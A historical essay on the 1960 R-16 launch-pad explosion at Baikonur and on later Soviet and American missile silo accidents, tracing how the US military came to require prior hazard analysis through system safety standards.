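The accounts may differ on the time left before launch because of the last delay, since the Kyiv account gives only the 19:00 launch time set the evening before. The number of people at the pad is more important. Nobody seems to have counted them, which is a sign of how little control the range had over the pad.

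### Nedelin, Yangel and Konoplev

Smithsonian magazine calls Nedelin the man who caused the accident and says there is some justice in its bearing his name. The American space writer James Oberg called it "the Nedelin Catastrophe" in his books and lectures while the Soviet Union was still keeping the facts secret. In an article reproduced by Encyclopedia Astronautica, Oberg recalls piecing the story together from scattered reports that a launch team had gone out to repair a fuelled missile. The name therefore came into use before anyone outside the Soviet Union could know what the engineers had proposed.

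The case against Nedelin is still strong. He chose the early date, and as chairman he could have sent people away or stopped the work. He had also heard that the control system had fired the wrong charges the day before. When people suggested that he leave, he reportedly replied, "What's there to be afraid of? Am I not an officer?" Siddiqi took the remark from a newspaper article published in December 1990, thirty years after Nedelin's death.

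Whatever his exact words, Nedelin stayed, and officers who served under him could hardly leave while he sat there. His closest associates said he went to the pad out of dedication. Other veterans said he only distracted the crew and made the pad less safe. Both groups may be right. He shared the danger with his men, which suggests that he did not expect the missile to explode, but his courage did not help the technicians, and his presence brought more people within reach of the fire.

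The evidence that he overruled the engineers is much weaker. Gerchik said that his own team had wanted to drain the tanks and was refused, but he had himself failed to clear the pad, which gave him a reason to remember the refusal clearly and perhaps to exaggerate it. Khrushchev's part is also uncertain. He followed the preparations closely, but neither RussianSpaceWeb nor the Kyiv account quotes any order from him to launch by a particular day.

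Yangel, the technical manager of the tests, was more responsible than accounts of a designer under a marshal's orders suggest. He sent an unfinished missile to the range, he too wanted the anniversary launch, and he broke safety rules by staying beside the missile during fuelling. The people under his technical direction accepted the leak. According to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, they also proposed doing the repairs with full tanks. The institute's account is otherwise very sympathetic to Yangel, so there was little reason to invent a detail that counts against him.

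Yangel survived because General Aleksandr Mrykin, Nedelin's deputy for missiles and space, invited him for a cigarette a few minutes before the explosion. Siddiqi adds that Mrykin was apparently thinking of giving up smoking and meant this cigarette to be his last. Khrushchev recalled in Time that a cigarette had saved Yangel.

In Chertok's account of the cigarette break, Andronik Iosifyan, a leading electrical engineer, went along and persuaded a colleague named Bogomolov, who did not smoke, to join them. The two men hoped to talk Yangel into delaying the launch again. If so, experienced engineers were worried about the missile in the last half hour, thought Yangel could still stop the launch, and felt they had to raise the matter away from the marshal. Only Chertok reports this purpose, and he wrote as a colleague of Yangel's rival.

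When the missile exploded, Yangel tried to run back to the pad, and his colleagues had to hold him back. According to the Kyiv account, he burned his hands trying to rescue people and returned to the fire once someone had bandaged the burns.

Konoplev's responsibility was narrower. His bureau had built the panel that burst the wrong membrane and the system that let a backup command start an engine on the ground. But he did not decide alone to fly the system after so little testing, and by working from the bus he exposed himself to any fault that remained in it. He and Nedelin both died at the pad, so neither could answer the survivors' accounts.

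The first Soviet article on the accident, published in the magazine Ogonyok in 1989, spread the blame more widely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*, it said that programme workers had ignored safety rules in their haste to catch up with the Americans. This is true of many people on the pad, but it does not distinguish between a technician who had orders to be there and a marshal who had no task beside the missile.

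*The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) proposes that the main contributing factor was a flaw in the whole system of safety management, which it attributes to cultural and political values. Gerchik could not give the marshal orders, which supports this view. But the marshal had also chaired the commission for three launches of Vostok prototypes from the same range between May and August 1960, without a disaster of this kind. In October he also had a promised date two weeks away, a missile that might not last another day, and no replacement ready before the holiday.

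## The investigation, the secrecy and the return to flight

That night Yangel reported to the Kremlin over a secure line that a fire during the final preparations had destroyed the propellant tanks and that there were a hundred or more casualties, including several dozen dead. A search for Nedelin was under way. Khrushchev ordered Brezhnev to Baikonur with a group of experts and, according to his son Sergei, warned them not to rush to judgement. They landed the next morning and reached the pad by nine o'clock. The missile lay on the ground, torn open, with its two stages still joined.

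### Brezhnev's commission

Siddiqi writes that a special commission under Yangel began investigating immediately, while RussianSpaceWeb describes only a commission under Brezhnev. There may well have been two. Siddiqi mentions a preliminary report that a technical commission wrote on 25 October, the day Brezhnev arrived. If Yangel led that commission, the missile's designer gave the government its first explanation of the loss.

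Brezhnev's group was hardly independent either. Its eight other members included Ustinov and Konstantin Rudnev, who ran the State Committee for Defence Technology. Rudnev's deputy, Lev Grishin, had also been one of Nedelin's deputies on the R-16's State Commission and was now in hospital with burns that would kill him. Two more members, Tyulin and Tabakov, came from institutes that had contributed heavily to the missile.

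These officials still found fault with both the missile and the managers of its testing. In their final report they gave the direct cause as a flaw in the design of the control system, which had allowed the valve that starts the second-stage engine to open during launch preparations. Earlier tests had not revealed the flaw. They also concluded that the managers had been too confident that such a complex vehicle would perform safely, and had made decisions without thorough analysis.

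The design flaw explains why the missile burned, but not why some 200 people were standing around it. According to Chertok, the commission also noted that far too many people were on the pad and that most of them should have been in bunkers. Overconfidence is a partial explanation, since a manager who believes a missile is safe sees little reason to send people away. But the managers went on even after the failures of 23 October had given them new reason to doubt the missile's safety. The conclusions that RussianSpaceWeb quotes do not mention the anniversary deadline, which would have been an awkward subject in a report to Khrushchev.

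The commission recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the order of work before launch, and better safety measures. It also wanted the range to repair the damaged pad and finish a second one within 10 to 15 days, so that testing could resume in November 1960.

That date is hard to reconcile with the other advice. The investigators had criticised hasty decisions, but they then set another very tight schedule. The chief designer of the control system, two of his colleagues and six people from Yangel's bureau were dead. Even without an accident, a second missile could hardly have flown before late November.

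Brezhnev told the staff at the range that the commission did not intend to punish anybody. "All guilty had been punished already," he reportedly said. Smithsonian magazine, drawing on Chertok, also describes an investigation without official blame, in which the authorities thought the survivors had been punished enough by being at the scene. But Chertok's memoir is also the source for a report that the authorities held one man, I. A. Doroshenko, accountable. Both could be true if Brezhnev meant only that there would be no trials and Doroshenko received a lesser penalty.

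Without the promise, engineers who expected prison would have had good reason to hide what they had done, and some were old enough to remember Stalin's arrests. But the promise also meant that nobody had to answer publicly for the decision to repair a fuelled missile. Yangel seems to have blamed himself. When Khrushchev asked why he was still alive, Yangel replied that he had walked away for a smoke and that it was all his fault. He later had a heart attack and was off work for months.

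### The air crash that never happened

The authorities under Khrushchev imposed total secrecy on the accident, according to the AFP report *Russia marks 50 years since horrific space launch disaster* (Smolchenko, 2010). The secrecy first affected the local hospital. According to RussianSpaceWeb, when buses brought in the survivors, officials refused to tell the doctors which "secret" chemical had poisoned the patients until after several demands. The site lists 49 survivors in intensive care, 16 of whom died over the following months. It is not clear whether the delay contributed to any of those deaths.

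On 26 October the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers announced in a short statement in the Soviet newspapers that Nedelin had died in an air crash. The statement named no other victims. Over the next few weeks the government announced the deaths of two more senior officials, without giving details. Officials advised the other victims' families to say that their relatives had also died in an air crash. Even at Baikonur, a town closed to outsiders, the grave had no memorial for three years. The survivors could not discuss the accident freely until 1990.

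News of the accident spread quickly inside the rocket industry, however. Korolev heard the same evening from a deputy at the range, who called on a restricted line. He told Arkady Ostashev, an engineer in his bureau, that Ostashev's brother Yevgeny had been involved, and let him fly to Baikonur. Ostashev needed fourteen hours to identify his brother's body. At least the senior people in the industry therefore knew about the accident, while the secrecy kept it from the public and from foreign governments, who might have asked why so many people were on the pad.

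The first fairly accurate report in the West came from the Italian news agency Continentale, which had a reputation as a "rumor factory" (Oberg, 1975, *Phantoms of Space*). On 8 December 1960 it reported that Nedelin had died in an explosion at a missile site with 100 other soldiers and scientists, and the New York Times picked up the story two days later. Only a year earlier, Continentale had published the names of Soviet cosmonauts who had supposedly died on secret flights, but James Oberg found no hard evidence for any of those deaths. Other stories within weeks of Nedelin's death claimed that a nuclear missile had killed him, or that Khrushchev had driven him to suicide after a failed attempt to put a man in orbit. Oberg blamed the Soviet news managers for such rumours, because their evasions and lies made almost any story believable.

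A few weeks after the explosion, an American Corona reconnaissance satellite took the first pictures of Baikonur from orbit. An American officer later told Oberg that the scorched area was "tremendous", but The Space Review suggests only that a sharp-eyed analyst might have noticed disturbed ground near the pad. The Americans did not publish what they had seen.

Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who worked for Western intelligence until his arrest, gave another version, in which a missile with a "nuclear propellant" killed 300 people. The Washington Post's *Soviet Secret Weapon Killed 300 in '60 Blast* (1965) repeated the story from the Guardian. In this account, the missile failed to leave the ground, the observers waited in their shelter for about 20 minutes, and it exploded when they came out. Penkovsky was right about Nedelin's death and the rush to test the weapon before the anniversary,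 but wrong about the propellant and almost certainly about the number of dead. Nedelin also had not taken shelter, as the observers did in Penkovsky's account. By October 1965, when the newspapers printed this story, the CIA had connected the explosion to the R-16.

Outsiders without access to secret files gave less accurate accounts. Oberg argued in a 1981 book that the rocket had been bound for Mars. This was a reasonable guess, because two Mars launches had failed earlier that October, the Soviets usually prepared three vehicles for a major space effort, and he believed the R-7 was the only large Soviet rocket flying at the time. But some evidence did not fit. The ships that tracked the Mars probes had started for home before the explosion, and the pad used for those launches was in service again five weeks later. In *Disaster at the Cosmodrome*, Oberg (1990) recalls that he was losing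 faith in the theory by 1988.

In April 1989, under Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of greater openness, the weekly Ogonyok published an article by Aleksandr Bolotin, who had been a young officer at the range. It identified the rocket as an intercontinental missile but, according to the Los Angeles Times, gave the toll only as "a significant number". The article also left the cause unclear. In the Los Angeles Times summary, an electrical distributor that workers were still installing somehow sent the command to start the engine. In Oberg's summary, a technician had probably plugged a cable for the first stage into the second. Neither summary mentions the resetting of the sequencer. More eyewitness accounts followed in 1990, and in April of that year Soviet television showed film of burning men running from a rocket, without explaining the footage. Yangel's first message, the preliminary accident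 report and the casualty lists were published only in 1994.

### How many people died

Russian officials still give more than one number. The Russian Emergencies Ministry's *24 октября* (2025), a notice for the 65th anniversary, gives an official toll of 78 and adds that Chertok put it at 126. Several other figures are also in circulation:

| Dead | Who gave the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
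| 54 | The Soviet government in 1989; also the number of plaques at the mass grave | At the grave, only people buried there |
| 74 | The acting commander of the range, October 1960 | Deaths at the pad, listed by name |
| 78 | A Russian state commission, 1994 | 74 at the pad and 4 in hospital |
| 92 | RussianSpaceWeb | The 74, plus 16 later deaths and 2 bodies found afterwards |
| 126 | Chertok | His total for the whole accident |
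| 60 to 150 | Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, 2010 | A range, because the exact number is uncertain |

The best-supported death toll is 74. It comes from the casualty list that Major General Efimenko, standing in for the injured Gerchik, signed on 27 and 28 October and that went to Brezhnev. The list has 57 military dead (37 officers and 20 sergeants and soldiers) and 17 civilian dead. It also has 49 injured, some of whom later died of their burns, so 74 is too low as a total.

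Oberg found the 54 plaques when he visited the grave in early 1990. Nedelin's name was missing, so he realised that they did not cover everyone. His guide said that Nedelin's body had been sent home for burial and guessed that about 40 others had too, which led Oberg to estimate nearly 100 dead. The Soviet government's 1989 figure of 54 may have come from the same plaques.

The death tolls of 78 and 92 differ mainly in how many people died in hospital. The 1994 commission counted four, and RussianSpaceWeb counts sixteen. RussianSpaceWeb also includes two soldiers whose bodies were found outside the launch complex after the list had been submitted. Its total of 92 is probably closer to the truth. If 54 of the 92 were buried in the mass grave, 38 were buried elsewhere, which is close to the guide's guess. But the same account puts 84 soldiers and officers in the mass grave and counts only 74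 military dead in total, so at least one of its figures is wrong.

Chertok's death toll of 126 is the most widely repeated. Siddiqi uses it in his main text, with a footnote giving a range from 92 to 165, and Smolchenko gives it as the number of people burned alive. The figure may originally have counted the injured as well as the dead, though this is only a guess. The October list contains 123 dead and injured people, and the two soldiers found later bring the total to 125. Yangel's first message also gave a single figure for the dead and injured together.

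The Roscosmos range is of little help. Its lower end must be wrong, because the list has 74 names, and its upper end would require dozens of deaths that do not appear in the named lists.

### The R-16 flies

The accident also delayed the Vostok programme, because many of the same organisations worked on both projects. Active work on the spacecraft stopped for more than two weeks. By 10 November the programme's managers no longer believed they could put a man in orbit in December, and they asked for two more test flights of the early version. Rudnev replaced Nedelin as chairman of the Vostok commission, and Kirill Moskalenko, the commander of the Moscow Military District, took over the Strategic Rocket Forces.

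The R-16 did not fly in November either, and made its first flight on 2 February 1961, 101 days after the explosion. Even after losing a missile, a pad and some of its best engineers, the programme was about four months ahead of its original schedule. Nedelin could have waited until December 1960, or even January, and still flown the missile earlier than it actually flew.

Accounts of the flight tests conflict. Some describe the flight of 2 February as a success. Oberg writes that the tests in 1961 were unsuccessful, probably because so many experienced engineers had died. Yet according to The Space Review, the missile entered service on 1 November 1961, nine months after its first flight. It is therefore unlikely that every test failed, but the missile may still have been unreliable, since the armed forces needed it badly and may have accepted it with faults. Oberg also wrote in 1990, before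 most of the Soviet documents were available.

The R-16 became the first practical Soviet intercontinental missile. The army first based it at Yurya, in northern Russia, where crews had to roll it out of a hangar, stand it upright and fuel it. Half of the missiles fired would have landed more than 2.7 kilometres from the target, but the warhead of five to six megatons made up for much of this inaccuracy. From 1963 some R-16s stood in underground silos, which had to be close together to share a fuelling system, so a single American missile could have destroyed several. By 1965 there were 202 R-16s in service, and the last were withdrawn in 1976.

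Oberg links the explosion to the Cuban missile crisis. By early 1962 the United States was deploying missiles by the squadron, and Khrushchev decided to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba. Oberg cites the space historian Curtis Peebles, who thought this would not have been necessary if the R-16 had succeeded sooner. When the crisis came in October 1962, the Soviet Union had fewer than 50 R-16s and perhaps only about 20 launchers ready for use.

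But the explosion delayed the first flight by about three months, and the missile still entered service almost a year before the Cuban missile crisis. Three more months of production might have added some missiles, but hardly enough to match the American force. The argument is stronger if the loss of engineers also slowed later tests and production, as Oberg believes. However, he does not compare their pace with what Yangel's bureau would otherwise have achieved, so the link to Cuba remains speculation.

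### The fires of 1963 and 1980

After the R-16 explosion, Baikonur began strictly controlling what everyone near a rocket did on launch day, according to the ministry's 2024 notice. The range also gained a military fire crew in December 1960, as the ministry explained in 2023. These sensible measures addressed the crowd on the pad and the rescue, but did not require anyone to look for new dangers before work began.

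The next fatal fire at Baikonur, exactly three years after the first, involved an R-9A, a version of Korolev's kerosene-and-oxygen rival to the R-16. On 23 October 1963 a crew was preparing a training missile in a silo and carelessly spilled kerosene during fuelling. Oxygen in the shaft rose to one and a half times the permitted level. The next day the crew noticed that a light at the entrance to the telemetry room was out. When somebody changed the bulb, a spark set fire to the kerosene vapour.

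The ministry and www1.ru's *The Day Rockets Don't Fly* (2025), a Russian summary of these accidents, give eight dead, while Smolchenko gives seven. In another version, eleven men were riding down the shaft in a lift when an electrical panel sparked. In both versions, men entered a closed space full of oxygen without realising the danger.

Far fewer people died than in 1960. Stricter control of the crew may have helped, but a silo also has much less room for spectators than an open pad. The fire is clearer evidence about the other lesson, on thorough analysis. Workers had spilled fuel in a confined shaft, and a day later other workers were handling electrical fittings there. Keeping unnecessary people away could not protect the men whose job was to go in. They needed someone to test the air first and keep the shaft closed until it was safe.

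Baikonur has launched no rockets on 24 October since then. The date is the rocket forces' official day of remembrance and also commemorates the 57 people who died at Plesetsk, the northern range, in 1973 and 1980, according to the ministry's 2021 notice.

The 1973 accident shows that draining a missile was dangerous. According to www1.ru, a Kosmos-3M rocket exploded as a crew was preparing to drain its propellants after a failed launch. The fire in the service tower killed nine people. But draining needs only a small crew, and Nedelin's commission could have sent everyone else away whether or not it chose to drain the R-16.

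The explosion of 18 March 1980 was much worse. A Vostok-2M, a satellite launcher from the R-7 family, blew up at Plesetsk during fuelling, a little over two hours before its planned launch. The fire killed 44 people at once, and four more soon died in hospital. The Vostok-2M had been flying for 16 years with only one failure in flight, and this would have been its 70th launch, whereas the missile that exploded in 1960 was new and had an untried control system. A฀flight record like the Vostok-2M's is much better evidence of how reliably a rocket flies than of how safe it is to fuel.

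The official investigators, under Leonid Smirnov, blamed the crew. They concluded that an unauthorised action by one crew member had caused material soaked in liquid oxygen to catch fire. Many of the crew were dead and could not defend themselves, and the investigators were reportedly under political pressure to blame the crew instead of the factory. Pravda reported a successful launch, and the Soviet press admitted the accident only in 1989, at first giving a death toll of 50.

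Evidence against the official explanation began to emerge on 23 July 1981, when another crew narrowly avoided the same kind of explosion. Engineers found that some of the rocket's filters contained lead solder, which could make hydrogen peroxide explode on contact. The rocket carried hydrogen peroxide as well as kerosene and oxygen, and the 1980 explosion happened just after the crew had finished loading the peroxide. Nobody could establish which kind of filter the destroyed rocket had contained, but in 1999 a new investigation ruled that lead solder was "probably" the cause.

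In 1980 the authorities first blamed the crew. The later finding of a material fault is probably correct, but the summary by www1.ru still gives both a design flaw and safety violations as causes. Brezhnev's commission did better in 1960, when it looked beyond the crew's actions and found a design flaw within days or weeks. The 1980 investigators looked no further than a supposed mistake by one of the dead, and crews kept fuelling rockets with the suspect filters for another sixteen months.

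## American silo losses and the requirement for prior hazard analysis

The US Air Force was also losing missiles in these years, and its accident boards also tended to blame a faulty part or a crew's mistake. But in 1962 the Air Force began requiring the companies that developed its missiles to carry out hazard analysis.

### The same hurry

The Air Force was developing two intercontinental missiles, Atlas and Titan I, which both burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, as the R-7 did. General Dynamics built Atlas, and the Martin Company built Titan I as a backup to Atlas. Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) describes intense political pressure on both projects to produce a nuclear deterrent.

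To save time, the Air Force prepared bases while engineers were still testing whether the missiles would fly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years’ Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*, the defence secretary approved the first base in November 1956, on part of an army camp in California that later became Vandenberg Air Force Base. Thor, which had a shorter range than Atlas, failed its first three flight tests between January and May 1957. Six days after the third failure, the government approved a second base, in Wyoming. The first Atlas flew two weeks later, lost thrust and was destroyed.

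Some of this confidence came from using the Atlas project's engine and guidance in Thor. Air Force/Space Digest (1964) credits these "building blocks" with making Thor's all-out start possible. One of the first seven Thors burned on the pad before launch.

Fly-fix-fly improved the missiles' flight record. One Titan I exploded on its pad at Cape Canaveral in August 1959, and another failed at launch that December. But *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 6*, a history of the Air Force unit there, records six successful long-range flights between February and June 1960. Over the whole programme, about seven in ten of the 67 Titan I launches were fully successful.

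The Americans also kept the technical details of their failures secret. General Dynamics' *Missile 1F Investigation Report* (1962), about an Atlas that exploded on a test stand, carries warnings about the espionage laws, and the Air Force did not clear it for public release until 1972. But the public could know that missiles had exploded. The Senate Committee on Armed Services' *Series of Explosions of Air Force's Atlas F Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1964) printed a subcommittee's hearings from that year without the classified passages.

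### The Titan I silo at Vandenberg

The Air Force kept Titan I underground with kerosene in its tanks. After a launch order, the crew would pump in liquid oxygen, raise the missile to the surface on an elevator and fire it. In June 1958, builders began work on a silo at Vandenberg for testing this equipment. According to the Cape Canaveral Space Force Museum's *VAFB Operational Silo Test Facility (OSTF)*, a missile went into the silo on 16 October 1960, eight days before the R-16 exploded at Baikonur.

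On 3 December the crew filled the missile with both propellants as a rehearsal for a test launch. They were lowering it, still full, when it fell to the bottom of the silo and exploded. Nobody was hurt, but the Air Force never repaired the silo. In *LOX and RP-1*, an article for an association of American missile veterans, Simpson (2006) blames a braking unit that failed on the way down.

An Air Force safety handbook from 1984, quoted by Leveson, gives a different explanation. The designers of a silo elevator had chosen its counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile. They had not considered that, "when you were not firing in anger", the crew would have to lower it again to drain it. The drive held until the last five feet of the descent, and then the missile fell. Leveson presents this as one of the Atlas F accidents, but the 40-foot silo and the fall during lowering match the Titan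 I at Vandenberg.

Both explanations may be true, since a brake can fail because its designers never expected it to carry that load, but they suggest different repairs. Engineers who blame the brake will fit a better one, while those who notice that the designers forgot about lowering a full missile will also check what else the designers forgot about that part of the job. The R-16's developers similarly had no procedure for draining the missile. In both countries, engineers had planned how to launch a fuelled missile but had given too little thought to calling off a launch.

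The Vandenberg crew survived because they were not beside the missile. Even so, the Air Force had thought too little about distance. According to the Cape Canaveral Space Force Museum's *VAFB Silo Launch Test Facility (SLTF)*, planners originally put the control centre for the next test silo 75 feet (23 metres) away. They moved it to 1,200 feet (366 metres) only after losing a silo in the explosion.

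### Four Atlas F explosions

The Atlas F, which entered service in 1962, also stood in a silo and rode an elevator to the surface. To test its reliability, Strategic Air Command had its crews practise everything except the launch. They removed the warhead and explosive devices, and pumped about 70,000 litres of liquid oxygen into a missile that already held some 45,000 litres of kerosene. They then raised the missile, simulated a flight, lowered it and drained the oxygen, watching through television cameras from a control centre.

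The Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee (1964) ordered a review of the missiles' reliability in January 1964, after a public dispute between Senator Barry Goldwater and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. By then Strategic Air Command wanted a loading exercise on every missile at least once every 90 days.

Four missiles exploded during these exercises in less than a year. Each explosion destroyed the missile and left the silo unusable. Simpson, who relies heavily on the Senate testimony, gives these explanations from the accident boards:

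| Date | Place | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 1963 | Walker, New Mexico | Contaminated oxygen, or broken bolts in an oxygen filter |
| 13 February 1964 | Walker | Leaked fuel ignited after the squadron commander cut power to cooling pumps; faults in the wiring and a drain line contributed |
| 9 March 1964 | Walker | The crew wrongly kept a pressure-relief valve closed |
| 14 May 1964 | Altus, Oklahoma | Probably a misaligned oxygen connection; the fire-suppression system also failed |

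In February, the crew saw liquid spill as the missile rose. The liquid was fuel, but a team that went to look found no sign of a leak. The commander then switched off an electrical circuit labelled "nonessential" on the advice of an experienced evaluation crew. The circuit powered the cooling pumps for the diesel generators, the main exhaust fan and the pump for the fire-suppression system. A generator overheated and ignited the fuel vapour. The fire burned through control wiring, which opened an oxygen valve, and the silo exploded. The board called the commander's order an error, but the circuit's label had made that error much easier to make.

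The March crew also had a reason for not venting oxygen from the missile when the elevator stuck after rising about three feet. The silo already contained too much oxygen. Pressure built up in the oxygen tank until the relief valve opened by itself. Extremely cold oxygen sprayed onto the steel cables holding the elevator, and the cables broke. The missile dropped three feet, the wall between its two tanks ruptured and the propellants exploded. The board blamed the crew's judgement, but to judge correctly the crew would have had to foresee what venting oxygen could do to the elevator cables.

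The May explosion happened just after the contractor had finished modifying the site to correct earlier faults. Workers had noticed that the oxygen connection was misaligned, and the records listed the problem as fixed.

None of the four explosions injured anyone. Television cameras and prompt evacuations helped, but so did luck, because in each case people approached or entered the silo of a loaded missile while the trouble was developing. In June 1963 technicians reached the last door before the missile but could not open it because of the pressure on the other side. In March 1964 a repair team was inside when the oxygen began to escape, 14 minutes before the first explosion. These exercises still risked far fewer people than the R-16 preparations did.

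People did die in other accidents in the American programme. According to the handbook Leveson quotes, five people died when a single fault in a hydraulic system let a 120-ton door fall. Simpson says that people died during silo construction, but that none of the major accidents killed anyone once the Air Force was operating Atlas and Titan I.

### Beyond the faulty part

The 1962 General Dynamics report is a good example of careful fly-fix-fly. On 13 May an experimental Atlas, similar to the F model, caught fire on a test stand less than two seconds after ignition and exploded a few seconds later, hurting no one. The board found that an oxygen valve had opened about a third of a second late, probably because moisture and rust had frozen in a bearing. The delay strained a pump shaft, a spinning part rubbed against the casing, and the friction started the fire.

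The board recommended ways to keep the bearing dry and prevent rubbing in the pump, as well as more exact timing on test films. These sensible changes might well have prevented another explosion of the same kind. But they could not have helped the crews in New Mexico, where the explosions involved a cooling circuit and elevator cables. Leveson's general criticism of fly-fix-fly is that it makes repeats of an accident less likely but does little to prevent accidents with other causes.

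The Air Force had long blamed individuals for accidents. By Leveson's figures, it lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, with 8,547 deaths, and most of the blame went to pilots. Engineers in the aircraft industry objected that designers had to build safety into an aircraft, just as they did performance. At a safety seminar in 1954, one of them, C. O. Miller, presented a paper that may have been the first to use the term "system safety". Repeated missile explosions strengthened the engineers' argument because missiles had no pilots to blame.

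On the first missile projects, every designer and manager was responsible for safety, but nobody had the specific job of checking how the parts would affect one another. An elevator designer could do good work without knowing where the missile would vent its oxygen. Leveson writes that many such problems went unnoticed until it was too late.

The companies also had trouble learning from one another's failures. In design notes, the Air Force Directorate of Aerospace Safety listed faults that "continually jeopardize our missile systems". It reported several attempts to set up a system for sharing information about defects, and blamed the difficulty of doing so on fast-changing technology and the large number of companies. Fly-fix-fly depends on designers learning about earlier failures, but designers in an industry this large often did not hear about them.

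### From Exhibit 62-41 to MIL-STD-882

In 1962 the Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division issued Exhibit 62-41, a specification for safety engineering in ballistic missile development. Only one of the five silo explosions, the one at Vandenberg, had happened by then. The Atlas F losses began in June 1963, so they can only have strengthened the case for a requirement that already existed. Leveson describes them before the exhibit, which makes them look like its cause.

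Fear of an accident with a nuclear weapon was probably at least as important. Minuteman, the next American missile, would stand ready to fire in large numbers. The *Fletcher Committee Report* (September 1961), a secret study of Minuteman's "flexibility and safety", predates the exhibit by months. Engineers could learn from a test missile's explosion, but an accidental nuclear launch was not an acceptable way to find faults. According to Leveson, the Defense Department concluded that fly-fix-fly was too costly in general and unacceptable for nuclear weapons.

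Minuteman was the first weapon with a formal system safety programme in its contract. Its engineers used some of the first fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from an unwanted event to its possible causes. Boeing's analysts looked separately at a launch that nobody had ordered and a launch that went wrong. They included equipment from seven companies, whereas the first missile projects had lacked this kind of work across company boundaries.

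MIL-S-38130, a 1963 Air Force specification, extended the approach from ballistic missiles to military systems in general. In 1966 the Department of Defense required a system safety programme in all contracts for developing or modifying a system. Its *Standard Practice for System Safety*, MIL-STD-882, followed on 15 July 1969. The standard set uniform requirements for these programmes, gave guidelines for writing a programme plan, and applied to equipment from ships and aircraft to electronics and munitions.

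In *Engineering Safety Into Missile-Space Systems*, Gordon describes the new discipline as a comprehensive approach to safety that the contract covered. Leveson writes that a contractor's engineers had to start at the concept stage, when they identified and ranked hazards, then tried to remove or control them before the main design decisions became final. They had to consider how parts, people and surroundings would affect one another, and continue this work through production, testing, use and disposal. Starting early mattered because, by an estimate that Leveson cites, designers make 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions affecting safety in the first phases of a project.

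A prior hazard analysis of the elevator at Vandenberg would have required its designers to consider, at the drawing stage, every trip it had to make, with the missile both full and empty. They might still have made a mistake, but they would have had a reason to think about the trip down.

As the customer, the military office running a project kept the power to refuse a design. Safety work was now part of the contract, so the office had grounds to reject a design that came without it. Safety engineers mainly supplied information for other people's decisions, and their advice could be ignored. The handbook quoted by Leveson describes a silo test that managers continued against the safety engineer's advice, despite dangerous levels of oxygen. The resulting fire destroyed the missile.

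*A Guide to DoD System Safety Processes and Organizations* (Hormuth, 1977) defines the aim of system safety as the "optimum degree of safety" within limits of effectiveness, time and cost. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977), which succeeded the 1969 standard, provided for tailoring the requirements to each contract. An American programme manager could therefore still face Nedelin's conflict between a safe missile and an early one. But the contractor now had to look for the dangers in advance, so the manager was more likely to know about them.

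NASA adopted system safety only after a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967. Before that, according to Leveson, its safety work had focused on protecting industrial workers. The Americans thus learned the need for hazard analysis partly through fly-fix-fly, the practice of correcting faults after an accident.

### The fire near Searcy

On 9 August 1965, three years after Exhibit 62-41, a fire in a Titan II silo near Searcy, Arkansas, killed 53 civilian workers. Only two of the men in the silo survived. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *August 9, 1965* calls it the worst disaster in the history of the American missile programme. By comparison, the first list from Baikonur named 74 dead.

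The workers were renovating the silo around a missile that was still full of propellant, though the Air Force had removed the warhead. Like the R-16, the Titan II burned hypergolic propellants, and at Searcy these almost caused a second disaster. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Accident (1965)*, the oxidiser would boil at 70°F (21°C), and the temperature around the missile reached 80°F (27°C) that evening. The temperature then fell, and the missile did not explode.

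Official investigators concluded that a welder had damaged a hydraulic line and set fire to the escaping fluid. Lay, a survivor, disagreed. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Missile silo fire killed 53* (2015), he testified in Washington that nobody was welding on level 2 that day, and he believed that wires had shorted out. A retired colonel told the newspaper that the Air Force had proved its case. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas puts the welder on level 3, in which case Lay could have been right about level 2 even if the welder started the fire.

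The cause of the fire does not explain why so many men died. Time's *Toll of a Titan* says the power failed and stopped the elevator, so the only way up was a single ladder. Two men became wedged together on it and blocked the others. The investigators blamed human error, but they also listed poor ventilation, no separate power for the elevator and no other exits. Anyone studying the silo's drawings could have found the last two before work began. A second exit might not have saved everybody, since the smoke suffocated the men within seconds, according to the Democrat-Gazette.

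The fire is strong evidence that a written requirement did not protect everyone who worked near a missile. It is weaker evidence against hazard analysis as a method, because the Air Force had announced Titan II in December 1959, well before the exhibit, and the men who died were altering a silo rather than developing a missile. The rule that explicitly covered modification contracts, and would have applied to this kind of work, came in 1966. Leveson does not say that the fire prompted it.

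The Searcy workers had jobs to do beside the full tanks, unlike many of the people around the R-16. But the Air Force could have drained the missile first, or allowed only a few men into the silo at a time.

### How much the analysis achieved

The Atlas F explosions stopped largely because the missile left service. Leveson writes that correcting its faults would have cost so much that the Air Force retired it and sped up Minuteman. That can be only part of the reason, because the Air Force announced the end of Atlas and Titan I on 24 May 1963, a week before the first Atlas F exploded. The accidents may have brought the retirement date forward. According to Simpson, people at the time of the 1964 hearings expected the Atlas F to stay in service for some time, but soon afterwards the Air Force scheduled all Atlas missiles for retirement by mid-1965.

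The new missiles also removed some of the old dangers. According to the Warren ICBM and Heritage Museum, liquid oxygen was very difficult to handle in an enclosed silo. Titan II's storable oxidiser could stay in its tanks, and Minuteman burned solid propellant. Crews could launch both missiles from inside the silo, so they no longer had to raise and lower a loaded missile. The Air Force wanted these changes mainly because Titan I took about a quarter of an hour to launch, and it would probably have made them without any hazard analysis. Titan II's propellants also brought a new danger, which appeared at Searcy.

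Better testing also helped. In February 1963, engineers at Vandenberg filled a Titan II with water instead of propellant, pulled it out of position with chains, and released it suddenly to imitate the shock of a nearby nuclear explosion. The tests showed that the missile's suspension needed centring devices and stronger jacks, which engineers then fitted at every site. They were still learning by operating the missile, but using water removed the risk of a propellant explosion.

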